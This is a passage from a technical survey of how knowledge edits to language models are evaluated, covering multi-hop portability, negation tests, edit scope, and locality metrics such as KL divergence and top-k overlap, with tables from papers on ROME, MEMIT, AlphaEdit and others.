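The last test uses only questions where the unedited model could already give the second fact, here the university's location, so a failure can't come from lacking that fact.

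Their 2023 results on GPT-J, in percent, show that a good score on rephrasings guaranteed little. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer. SERAC, from Mitchell and colleagues, stores edits in a memory and uses a classifier to decide when they apply.

| Method | Rephrasings | Another name | Reversed relation | One more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 49.2 | 73.0 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 5.5 |
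| Transformer-Patcher | 95.0 | 96.7 | 33.6 | 3.1 |
| MEND | 97.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 11.3 |
| ROME | 94.9 | 37.4 | 46.4 | 50.9 |
| MEMIT | 87.2 | 27.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 |
| IKE | 99.9 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 55.4 |

ROME's edits carried over to 94.9% of rephrasings but only 37.4% of questions that used another name, which suggests that ROME had attached the new fact to a particular string of words. FT-L scored 73.0% on the questions that used another name, which is odd because it succeeded on only 54.7% of the edit prompts themselves. It may have tied the new answer to the wording of the question, regardless of whom the question was about. The table has no row for the unedited model, so the scores near 50% are hard to interpret.

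HalluEditBench includes that comparison, for chains of up to six steps, and the result is worse for editing. For example, one edit corrects OpenAI's chief scientist from Ilya Sutskever to Jakub Pachocki, so the model should then answer that the chief scientist was born in Poland, not Russia. Most methods scored below the unedited model on such questions, and putting the fact in the prompt helped only marginally. Huang and colleagues suggest that models memorize answers to some multi-step questions without combining the facts. A model can also name the right country while thinking of the wrong person, if both people were born there. Questions that can be answered in either of these ways don't test the edit, and an evaluator can remove them by keeping only questions whose correct answer differs from the unedited model's answer.

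### Where the edited fact sits in the chain

Much of the later work uses MQuAKE, a set of edits that introduce false facts, with questions that chain two, three or four facts. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), for instance, reports accuracy for each chain length. Accuracy also depends on where the edited fact falls in the chain.

Answering the question "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" takes two steps: identifying the building, then identifying its country. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building, it changes the first step and the answer becomes France. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, it changes the last step and the answer becomes Spain.

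He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used ROME to edit GPT-J and tested it on two-step questions in which the edited fact came either first or last. They also scored each step separately. The prompt encouraged the model to answer without writing out the steps. When the edited fact came first, the model got that fact right 92.5% of the time and the other fact 90.8% of the time. If the errors were independent and the model had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 84% of the full questions correctly, but it answered 28.3%. When the edited fact came last, it answered 3.9% of the full questions correctly.

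Their explanation is that a language model works through its layers in order, so it has to identify the building in an early layer before a later layer can supply the country. An edit to the second fact does nothing if it sits in a layer that the computation has already passed. Writing the same fact into six layers raised average two-step accuracy from 16.1% to 31.6% but reduced specificity on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0%. An evaluator who looked only at the two-step questions would have preferred the six-layer version and missed the loss of specificity.

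Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, as Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters:

| Position of the edited fact | Fine-tuning | AlphaEdit | ROME on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, so the answer is another fact | 30% | 46–53% | 28.3% |
| Last step, so the answer is the edit target | 81–89% | 2–12% | 3.9% |

The ROME column comes from He and colleagues, who used a different model and different questions, but it shows the same pattern as AlphaEdit. Both methods attach the new fact to the subject's name, which never appears in a last-step question. Fine-tuning trains the model to produce the target, which is enough when the target is the answer.

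An average over both kinds of question therefore depends on the proportion of each. In Shi's main test of Qwen2.5-7B, 241 of 300 questions ended in the edit target. Fine-tuning scored 71% overall, which is consistent with 81% on those questions and 30% on the other 59. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would score about 40%.

Perfect accuracy is also too high a standard for these small models. Without editing, they correctly answered only 51% to 54% of the first-step chains from their original facts. Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, reached 62% to 71%. It trains the model so that a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of X" produces the same internal state as the new country's name.

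Other 2026 results look much better. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) reports about 83% portability on MQuAKE for Qwen3 after training on multi-step questions, compared with 91% to 94% when the prompt contained the correct new facts. Shi tried a version of that training on smaller models, which scored 34% to 38% on first-step questions with answers limited to ten tokens. These scores are not comparable with the Qwen3 results because the models, the mix of questions and the answer length limits differ.

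### Asking for the opposite

All the tests so far count it as a success when the model produces a new answer. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edited model also produces the edit target where it would be wrong. For example, they changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, using "is not English" in the edit and ending the test prompt in "is".

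They tested nine methods of the locate-then-edit family, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The table gives the range across methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as the percentage of cases in which the model produced the edit target exactly:

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6–98.4 | 66.9–76.7 | 96.0–97.8 | 75.6–86.4 |
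| zsRE | 93.6–96.4 | 83.0–88.6 | 93.6–95.7 | 81.9–91.9 |
| WikiData-based false facts | 65.1–78.3 | 4.2–8.2 | 59.4–73.8 | 34.2–55.8 |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7 | 52.4–64.9 | 77.2–95.9 | 67.3–81.8 |

The second and fourth columns of figures should be low. Liu and colleagues subtract them from the ordinary scores to get *rectified efficacy*. For MEMIT on CounterFact, this is 98.2 − 69.4 = 28.8 points. They conclude that the edits link a name to a target, largely regardless of the words between them. They compare this shortcut to the tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it.

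Their claim that every method collapses on all four datasets is too strong, because on the WikiData-based set the models rarely completed "is not" with the target. But the target was still more probable than the old answer in 76% to 81% of cases, even though the old answer is the correct completion after the edit.

The cause of this failure is less certain because the results tables have no row for the unedited model. That model might also complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it often did, part of the failure would come from how the model handles negation and not from the edit.

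Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models to judge statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. AlphaEdit on Llama-3 produced the target for 91.4% of MQuAKE edits but judged only 33.5% of the statements true. On CounterFact the gap was smaller, 95.6% against 76.5%. Every statement in this test is true after the edit, so a model that had become more inclined to answer "true" would score well. That may explain why EMMET on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct produced the target for 38.2% of MQuAKE edits but scored 74.1% on the statements, while the other methods scored below 19%. Adding false statements to the test would show whether EMMET had made the model more inclined to answer "true".

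### Surface compliance

Gu and colleagues give the model the question with the old and new answers as options and ask it to pick one. Another version adds "I am uncertain" as a third option. They call it *surface compliance* when a model generates the new answer but doesn't choose it from the options.

| Model | New answer generated exactly | New answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1% | 33.7% |
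| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit passes this test. RLEdit and UltraEdit barely improve on the unedited model, and in another comparison in the paper they do worse than it, with many more "uncertain" choices. The test took 0.88 minutes, compared with an estimated 651 minutes for a judge model making one call at a time.

Gu and colleagues interpret surface compliance as a sign that the edit never replaced the old memory, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the edit does not carry over to a different task. They also report the reverse, where a model chooses the new answer but fails to generate it, so neither format directly shows what the model has stored.

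Even with AlphaEdit, the share of new answers chosen fell from 79.4% to 5.9% when the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, below the unedited model's 14.0%. Editing the same facts again also had lasting effects. After the researchers replaced the new answers with false ones and then restored them, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the restored answers only 56.8% of the time.

Huang and colleagues argued with the model for up to ten turns, using messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." Scores fell sharply for all methods on Llama2-7B, but barely changed for ROME and MEMIT on Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B. However, the score counts "Yes" replies, so a model that agrees with everything would look robust.

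### Where the scope ends

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, and the evaluator asks which country the tower is in. Under portability, the answer should change to Japan, because Tokyo is in Japan. But the locality rule in the *UniEdit* (2025) benchmark requires the model to keep its answers about the edited subject for every relation except the edited one. Country and city are different relations, so under a literal reading the answer must stay France, and no edit can pass both tests.

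For some edits, it is easy to tell which facts should not change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The country's capital, currency, language and continent must stay the same, since none depends on who is president.

The Eiffel Tower is harder because the edit doesn't settle which old facts survive. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call the old facts that an evaluator holds fixed the *deduction anchor*. If $E$ is the edit and $A$ the anchor, the edit's proper scope is everything that follows logically from the two together:

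$$\text{editing boundary} = \mathcal{B}(A \cup E)$$

If $A$ contains "Tokyo is in Japan", the Eiffel Tower is now in Japan. If it instead contains "The Eiffel Tower is in France", Tokyo is now in France. If it contains both, the facts contradict each other, and if it contains neither, the question has no answer.

One way to clarify which facts an edit should affect is to replace the bare fact with a description of an event that explains the change. GPT-3.5 wrote these descriptions for CounterFact edits, along with five questions for each. At least one of the five can't be answered from the event, and the model should reply "I don't know" to it. The line between affected and unaffected facts still depends on what GPT-3.5 wrote.

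Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that some consequences of an edit have no agreed answer. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right change also depends on what the model already believed, which evaluators rarely check.

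Hase and colleagues generated sentences from Wikidata facts, trained a language model on them from scratch, and used Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how probable each related fact should be after an edit. The edited model's probabilities consistently diverged from the calculated ones. This shows that disputed labels do not fully explain poor results on tests of an edit's consequences, although the setting is far simpler than ordinary language.

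For ordinary models, an evaluator can at least decide before the test whether the answer to each question should change, should stay the same, or is undecided, and leave the undecided questions out of both scores. Edits that correct real errors leave fewer questions undecided than invented edits do, because the evaluator can look up the consequences. For example, when Lionel Messi joined Inter Miami, he also began playing in Major League Soccer, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose which related facts to hold fixed.

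## Checking that other answers stayed the same

A locality score depends on which out-of-scope prompts the evaluator picks and what they compare the edited model's answers with. Different choices can make the same edited model look almost untouched or badly damaged.

### Which prompts to ask

Take the CounterFact record that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. An evaluator could check five kinds of prompt:

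| Kind of prompt | Example | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | "When was the clock tower built in London?" | broad damage to the model |
| Near neighbour | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | the new answer spreading to similar subjects |
| Neighbour after the edit statement | the same prompt, after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." | spreading that starts when the text names the edited subject |
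| Another fact about the subject | "In what year was Danielle Darrieux born?" | damage to whatever else the model knows about Darrieux |
| Context sharing a target word | "The storming of the Bastille began the", where the next word is "French" | damage to the word itself |

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) explains that CounterFact finds neighbours by looking for other people who share the old answer, here French. The ten prompts in the Darrieux record cover only eight people, because three prompts are about the politician François Bayrou. French is the right answer to all ten, so they can't reveal damage to facts about speakers of other languages. The record also contains prompts about native English speakers such as J. R. R. Tolkien, but the standard probability scores don't use them.

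Meng and colleagues made 10,000 edits to GPT-J from each of the two standard datasets, which allows a comparison between unrelated questions and neighbours:

| Method | Unrelated zsRE questions answered correctly | CounterFact neighbours where the true answer beats the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 27.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 24.1% | 46.9% |
| MEND | 22.4% | 83.0% |
| ROME | 0.9% | 50.2% |
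| MEMIT | 26.6% | 73.7% |

Fine-tuning lowers scores by 3 points on unrelated questions and by 37 points on neighbours. MEMIT barely lowers scores on unrelated questions but lowers them by 10 points on neighbours. The edits and scoring rules again differ between the columns.

Two rows also show how a locality score can mislead by itself. MEND kept 83.0% of its neighbours because it barely changed the model. The new answer beat the old one on 15.7% of edit prompts, compared with 15.2% before editing. ROME almost certainly broke the model, though its locality score of 50.2% suggests only moderate damage. It also scored about 50% on the edit prompts and rephrasings, as random choice would, and answered fewer than 1% of the zsRE questions correctly.

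WikiBigEdit tests locality with questions about the same subjects and relations as the edited facts, while zsRE uses questions unrelated to the edit. *HoReN* reports results on both. The difference matters most for methods that store edits outside the original weights. After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE scores 1.00 on locality and 0.05 on generalization. Its stored edits rarely apply even to a rephrasing of the edit prompt, so they are unlikely to interfere with an unrelated question.

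### Neighbours preceded by the edit statement

A neighbour prompt on its own doesn't mention the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that much of the damage appears only when the text does mention it. For example, they used ROME to change the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2-medium, a small OpenAI model. If the text mentioned the Louvre first, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". They call such an edit a *loud fact*.

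CounterFact+ measures the problem by placing the edit statement in front of every neighbour prompt. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the true answer stayed more probable than the new one when edits were made one at a time. FT-L here is constrained fine-tuning of a single layer.

| Method | GPT-2 XL, neighbour alone | GPT-2 XL, after the statement | GPT-J, neighbour alone | GPT-J, after the statement |
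|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 78 | 52 | 83 | 63 |
| FT-L | 71 | 38 | 79 | 54 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 | 82 | 40 |

The unedited model also does worse after the statement, probably because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. A raw score on CounterFact+ therefore overstates the harm from editing, so edited models should be compared with the unedited model on the same prompts. On GPT-J, adding the statement widens ROME's deficit relative to the unedited model from 4 points to 30, MEMIT's from 1 to 23, and FT-L's from 4 to 9. FT-L replaces MEMIT as the best method on this measure, although its edits carry over to fewer rephrasings.

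This probably happens because ROME and MEMIT attach the new answer to the subject's name. When the name appears in a prompt, the new answer can affect what the model predicts later in the text, even about somebody else. Ordinary neighbour prompts don't contain the name, which would explain why these methods look safe when tested on them.

A conversation about Darrieux that turns to Montesquieu has much the same structure as the test, and so does a document that discusses both, even if few people would type the edit statement and then ask about a neighbour. The test uses a single sentence followed by a short prompt, so it is unknown how far the effect extends to real conversations. The largest model in the comparison has 6 billion parameters. The edited models did somewhat better as size increased, but so did the unedited ones.

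### What to compare the answers with

Every locality score in this section is an average over prompts. If $O_i$ is the set of out-of-scope prompts for edit $i$, and $s(x)$ is the score on one prompt, then:

$$\text{locality} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{x \in O_i} s(x)$$

The simplest comparison is with a reference answer $y_x$ from the dataset:

$$s_{\text{reference}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[f'(x) = y_x\right]$$

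Evaluators usually score zsRE this way, often with partial credit for each token under teacher forcing.

CounterFact compares the reference answer with a rival. A neighbour's true answer is always the edit's old answer $y_i^{\text{old}}$, and the rival is the edit's new answer $y_i$. *Neighbourhood success* counts the prompts on which the true answer is still more probable:

$$s_{\text{neighbourhood}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[P'(y_i^{\text{old}} \mid x) > P'(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

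The last option is to compare the model with itself before the edit, which needs no reference answer. *HoReN* defines locality as plain agreement between the two models:

$$s_{\text{agreement}}(x) = \mathbf{1}\left[f'(x) = f(x)\right]$$

Agreement can't register a change in probabilities that is too small to change the answer. *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$:

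$$D_{\text{KL}}(x) = \sum_{w \in V} P(w \mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(w \mid x)}{P'(w \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. Lower is better, unlike the other scores.

*Top-k overlap* is easier to read because it runs from 0 to 1. With $S_k(x)$ for the pre-edit model's $k$ most probable tokens and $S'_k(x)$ for the post-edit model's:

$$s_{\text{top-}k}(x) = \frac{|S_k(x) \cap S'_k(x)|}{k}$$

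Here is a small example with invented numbers and a vocabulary of four words. The prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is", after the Darrieux edit:

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| English | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Latin | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| German | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The KL divergence is:

$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.30} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.20} + 0.06\ln\frac{0.06}{0.40} + 0.04\ln\frac{0.04}{0.10}$$

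$$= 0.785 - 0.069 - 0.114 - 0.037 = 0.565$$

Nearly all of the total comes from the fall in the probability of "French", because the formula weights each word by its probability before the edit. If the pre-edit model picks words at random according to its own probabilities, the post-edit model gives those words a probability that is lower by a factor of $e^{0.565}$, or about 1.8, on a geometric average. Swapping the two models in the formula would give 0.69, so a paper has to state which model comes first. The pre-edit model usually does.

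The other scores disagree about this prompt:

| Comparison | Reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | the model now answers "Latin" | 0 |
| Neighbourhood success | "French" still beats "English" | 1 |
| Agreement with the pre-edit model | the answer changed from "French" to "Latin" | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | only "French" is in both pairs | 0.5 |
| Top-3 overlap | the same three words, in a different order | 1 |

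Neighbourhood success compares only the correct answer with the one the edit inserted, so a model can get a perfect score even if it now gives a different wrong answer for Montesquieu's language. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added KL divergence to CounterFact. After the Louvre edit, for example, the model also became more likely to write "Vatican", which can't be detected by comparing "Paris" with "Rome".

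Their KL figures are useful only relative to one another. On GPT-J, placing the edit statement before the prompt raises ROME's divergence about fivefold, to 0.000018, and MEMIT's about elevenfold. These values are far too small to have come from the formula as written. In the same test, the true answer is on average 0.11 more probable than the new one in the unedited model, but 0.12 less probable after ROME. Pinsker's inequality gives the smallest KL divergence possible for a given shift in probabilities, and for this shift the average divergence must be at least 0.026. The code may have averaged over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of summing over it as the formula does.

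A comparison with the pre-edit model can also depend on a reference answer. Mitchell and colleagues define locality as the KL divergence between the pre-edit and edited models' probability distributions over complete answers. Summing over every possible answer would take too much computation, so they approximate the divergence by feeding both models the reference answer and comparing their predictions at each of its tokens.

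The choice of comparison matters most when the pre-edit model was already wrong. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' examples, an edit corrects the president of Mexico to Andrés Manuel López Obrador. Asked for the vice president, the model answered "Yadier Benjamin Ramos" before the edit and "Andrés Manuel López Obrador" afterwards. Both answers are wrong, since Mexico has no vice president. The model therefore scores zero against a reference answer both times, and the score shows no damage even though the edit has plainly spread to a neighbouring question.

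### Reference answers that the model never gave

This situation is common in the standard datasets. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* measures how well reference answers describe a model that nobody has edited. The researchers drew 2,000 locality prompts from each of zsRE and CounterFact and had Llama-3-8B-Instruct respond to them. A judge model, GPT-5 nano, then decided whether each response agreed with the reference. Only 33% did on zsRE and 51% on CounterFact. The researchers scored the two groups separately:

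| Score of the unedited model | zsRE, agrees with reference | zsRE, disagrees | CounterFact, agrees | CounterFact, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Token match, teacher forcing | 40.6% | 37.6% | – | – |
| True answer beats the rival | – | – | 97.6% | 81.2% |

Exact match is nearly useless on zsRE. Even when the model knew the answer, it almost never gave it in exactly the dataset's words.

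Teacher forcing has the opposite problem, because it gives nearly the same score whether or not the model knows the answer. For example, once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was. A 3-point fall in this score could therefore mean anything from a trivial change to the loss of everything the model knew about these questions.

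The 81.2% is less of a problem. A model can reasonably give French a higher probability than English for Montesquieu without having French as its first answer, and a fall from 81.2% would still show that the new answer was spreading. But a pass is not evidence that the model's first answer was correct before the edit, or that it still is.

With this model, the standards that out-of-scope answers should stay the same and that they should be correct can therefore conflict on up to two thirds of the zsRE questions. One remedy is to keep only the questions that the unedited model answers correctly, so that both standards require the same answer. But this would discard most of zsRE and exclude cases like the vice president of Mexico, where one wrong answer replaces another.

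### Weakening the protective term in MEMIT

To find out which scores respond to side effects, the researchers needed a way to produce more or less of them on purpose. MEMIT has a setting that does roughly this. It chooses the weight change $\Delta$ by minimizing a sum of two terms:

$$\sum_{i}\left\|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\right\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j}\left\|\Delta k_j\right\|^2$$

Here $W$ is the weight matrix that MEMIT edits. Each $k_i$ is the internal representation of an edited subject, and $m_i$ is the output that would lead to the new answer. The first term is small when the edits succeed. In the second, protective term, each $k_j$ represents a piece of unrelated text, and $\Delta k_j$ is the change the edit makes to the matrix's output on that text. A larger $\lambda$ gives the protective term more weight. When Meng and colleagues raised $\lambda$ on GPT-J, specificity increased steadily,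 but efficacy and generalization fell.

The researchers made 2,000 edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with $\lambda$ set anywhere from 100 times its usual value to a hundredth of it. "Same top token" is top-1 overlap, the percentage of prompts on which the most probable next token stayed the same:

| $\lambda$ | CounterFact: true answer beats rival | CounterFact: same top token | CounterFact: KL divergence | zsRE: token match, teacher forcing | zsRE: same top token |
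|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3 | 100 | 0 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 0.015 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 150,000 | 89.2 | 86.5 | 0.127 | 42.2 | 56.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 0.431 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 1,500 | 87.2 | 74.3 | 0.539 | 43.1 | 38.4 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 0.552 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

From the strongest protection to the weakest, the rival-answer score on CounterFact falls only from 89.7 to 87.1, while top-1 overlap falls from 95.4 to 74.1. At the usual setting, 2,000 edits lowered the rival-answer score by less than 2 points but changed the most likely next token on nearly a quarter of the neighbour prompts. Someone who saw only the rival-answer score would therefore underestimate how much the edits had changed.

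The zsRE column for teacher forcing is stranger because every edited model scores higher than the unedited one, which would mean that editing improved the preservation of old answers.

The paper concludes that the existing scores are insensitive and only weakly related to the strength of protection. This is fair for the reference-answer scores but too harsh on the rival-answer score. The paper bases its claim of a weak relation on *Kendall's tau*, which compares two rankings pair by pair and is 1 if every pair is in the same order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The rival-answer score reaches 0.87 because it puts 14 of the 15 pairs of rows in the right order. It changes only slightly, but with thousands of prompts a difference of 2.6 points is probably more than noise.

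On zsRE, both reference-answer scores mostly rise as protection weakens, when they should fall. The paper's figures for them, 0.60 and 0.73, look respectable only because they ignore the sign.

The rival-answer score is also much more sensitive on other models. As protection weakened, it fell from 85.5 to 68.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 77.8 to 68.4 on GPT-2 XL. Top-1 overlap fell further, to 53.8 on Qwen and 57.9 on GPT-2 XL.

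### Whether the scores rank methods consistently

The researchers then compared ten editing methods on both datasets, again with 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table includes five of these methods. PMET is a variant of MEMIT.

| Method | CounterFact: edits that took | CounterFact: true answer beats rival | CounterFact: same top token | zsRE: token match, teacher forcing | zsRE: same top token |
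|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6 | 89.3 | 100 | 38.6 | 100 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.3 | 46.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 71.2 | 45.3 | 32.6 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 61.2 | 47.8 | 13.1 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 2.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 97.7 | 39.3 | 53.1 |

RLEdit provides the clearest evidence that teacher-forced reference scores can miss changes to other answers. On zsRE, it scores 36.7, only 2 points below the unedited model, yet the most probable next token stays the same on fewer than 2% of the prompts. Under teacher forcing, PMET appears to preserve zsRE answers better than MEMIT does, but its top-1 overlap is far lower. AlphaEdit, which replaces the protective term with another way of preserving existing knowledge, nearly matches MEMIT on the rival-answer score but is 6 points lower on top-1 overlap.

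If locality is a stable property of a method, a good score should rank the methods similarly on both datasets. The paper reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.10 for the existing scores and 0.82 for KL divergence and top-k overlap. The existing scores also rank the methods less consistently on GPT-2 XL (0.11 versus 0.62) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (−0.18 versus 0.72).

The 0.10 makes the existing scores look somewhat worse than they are. It averages 0.28 for exact match, which is the only like-for-like comparison and is still low, with −0.09 for a comparison between two different scores. Because zsRE has no rival answers, that second comparison uses the rival-answer score on CounterFact and teacher-forced token match on zsRE. The ten methods are also not ten independent cases, since MEMIT and three related methods differ by only 0.1 points in top-1 overlap on CounterFact.

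Consistent rankings are also not enough to show that a score measures harm. A score based only on the size of the weight change might rank the methods consistently without measuring whether the answers became worse.

### What the new scores leave out

The paper computes KL divergence and top-k overlap only on the first token after the prompt. On CounterFact, that token is often the answer, because the prompts are unfinished sentences. On zsRE, the prompts are questions, and a chat model may begin its reply with something else. Suppose the question is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?" and the correct answer is Hugo Weaving. If the model switches from "The actor was Hugo Weaving" to "Hugo Weaving", the first token changes even though the answer is the same. If it still begins with "The actor was" but then names somebody else, top-1 overlap does not detect the change.

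The zsRE results show a sign of the harmless kind of change. At MEMIT's usual setting, exact match on unrelated questions rises from 0.2% to 5.2%. This is probably because 2,000 edits with short targets taught the model to reply with a bare name, not because it learned the answers to questions it had never seen. If so, part of the fall in top-1 overlap to 43.6% comes from a new style of reply. Some developers would care about that, for instance if other software reads the output, but it is different from forgetting facts.

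Open-ended prompts cause a similar problem on CounterFact. One neighbour prompt, about an American football player, is "Clay Matthews Jr., the". The reference answer is "linebacker", but "former" would be just as good a continuation, and a switch from one to the other counts as a change.

WISE may be an example of damage that top-1 overlap can miss. On CounterFact, it keeps the same top token on 97.7% of prompts, far more than MEMIT does, but its rival-answer score is 6 points below the unedited model's, while MEMIT's is 2 points below. The changes must affect either less probable tokens or tokens later in the answer.

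Judging scores by how closely they follow $\lambda$ also favours the new ones. The protective term penalizes any change in the edited layer's output, harmful or not, so a score that registers any change in the final probabilities should follow $\lambda$ closely. The researchers acknowledge that the strength of protection does not fully determine locality. Even KL divergence doesn't always follow $\lambda$ consistently. On Qwen and zsRE, it fell slightly at the weakest protection, from 5.02 to 4.76, and its Kendall's tau was 0.73.

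It would be more direct to measure whether the meaning changed. People or a judge model could compare the full answers from before and after the edit and mark whether they mean the same thing. Researchers could then check which easily computed score best predicts those marks. Until that is done, a high KL divergence is a good reason to read some of the answers, but not proof of damage. A low one is more reassuring, as long as the prompts are close enough to the edit and the first token is part of the answer.

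### A test with three levels

Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, combine several kinds of prompt and comparison. Their edits stop a model from reproducing a passage of text word for word. An edit works by making particular words in the passage less probable, so the obvious risk is to other texts that need the same words. They check for side effects at three levels:

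1. **Same-target contexts.** These are other texts in which the next token is one of the targeted words. The test counts only contexts where the unedited model predicts that token correctly, and the damage is the percentage that it gets wrong after the edit.
2. **Random contexts.** For 20 random contexts per edit, the researchers measure the KL divergence between the pre-edit and post-edit model.
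3. **Broad performance.** They measure how well the model predicts Wikipedia text and how accurately it answers questions from three general benchmarks.

In the first level, too, the reference is always the model's own prediction, which avoids reference answers that the model never gave. The level is also large, with 35,065 pairs of edit and context on OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

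The table compares the paper's method, OVE-MA, with an earlier one, REVS. OVE-MA limits the number of weight updates per edit, and the researchers restored the original weights before each new edit.

| Model | Method | Same-target damage | KL divergence, random contexts | Largest benchmark loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | OVE-MA, 5 updates | 19.3% | 0.0004 | 0.3 |
| OLMo-7B | OVE-MA, 20 updates | 53.3% | 0.0023 | 0.6 |
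| OLMo-7B | REVS | 4.1% | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| Llama2-7B | OVE-MA, 5 updates | 4.3% | 0.0024 | 0.0 |
| Llama2-7B | OVE-MA, 20 updates | 16.0% | 0.0148 | 0.2 |
| Llama2-7B | REVS | 12.4% | 1.0619 | 8.8 |

After 20 updates to OLMo-7B, the edited model fails on more than half of the same-target contexts, while its results on random contexts and benchmarks hardly change. Few positions in most text require the targeted words, so a random sample contains few affected cases.

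But testing same-target contexts can't replace the broader checks. On Llama2-7B, REVS does less damage in same-target contexts than OVE-MA with 20 updates, but far more everywhere else. Some of that wider damage may come from poorly fitting settings, because parts of the REVS configuration assume a larger vocabulary than Llama2 has. With adjusted settings, the KL divergence was still 0.69 and the largest benchmark loss was still 7.2 points.

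Two versions of OVE-MA on OLMo-7B also rank in opposite orders at the first two levels. The standard version, which suppresses the targeted word, damages 19.3% of same-target contexts and has a KL divergence of 0.0004. The other version, which promotes the model's second choice, damages 9.0%, but its KL divergence is about 15 times higher.

The same-target figures probably understate the damage. For each targeted word, Hakimi and colleagues sampled up to 40 contexts and kept the 20 in which the unedited model gave that word the highest probability. These high-probability predictions are harder for an edit to change.

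## Overall accuracy ratios and general benchmarks, after one edit and after many

Locality tests use prompts chosen for how they relate to the edit. An evaluator can also run the model on an ordinary test set before and after the edit and compare the two accuracies. This can catch damage that nobody thought to test for, but only if there is enough of it to change the overall accuracy.

### The accuracy ratio and drawdown

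The *accuracy ratio* is post-edit accuracy divided by pre-edit accuracy on the same test data. *Transformer-Patcher* defines it for a model $f_0$ that becomes $f_T$ after $T$ edits:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[f_T(x) = y\right]}{\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbf{1}\left[f_0(x) = y\right]}$$

When $D$ is a sample of 10,000 examples that the model learned from, the paper calls this the *training retain rate*. When $D$ contains examples the model has never seen, it is the *test retain rate*.

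*Drawdown* is the plain difference between the two accuracies. With $A$ for accuracy before editing and $A'$ for accuracy afterwards:

$$\text{drawdown} = A - A' = A\,(1 - R)$$

The researchers tested two small models. One labels factual claims from the FEVER dataset as true or false, and got 76.9% of the test claims right before editing. The other answers zsRE questions and got 23.1% right. For each model, they split a stream of new examples into 20 parts and ran through each part separately, correcting every mistake as it came up. Each run took about 63 edits on FEVER and 139 on zsRE.

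The table gives the average test results, with drawdown in percentage points, calculated from the ratios. "Kept" is the share of edits that still held at the end of a run.

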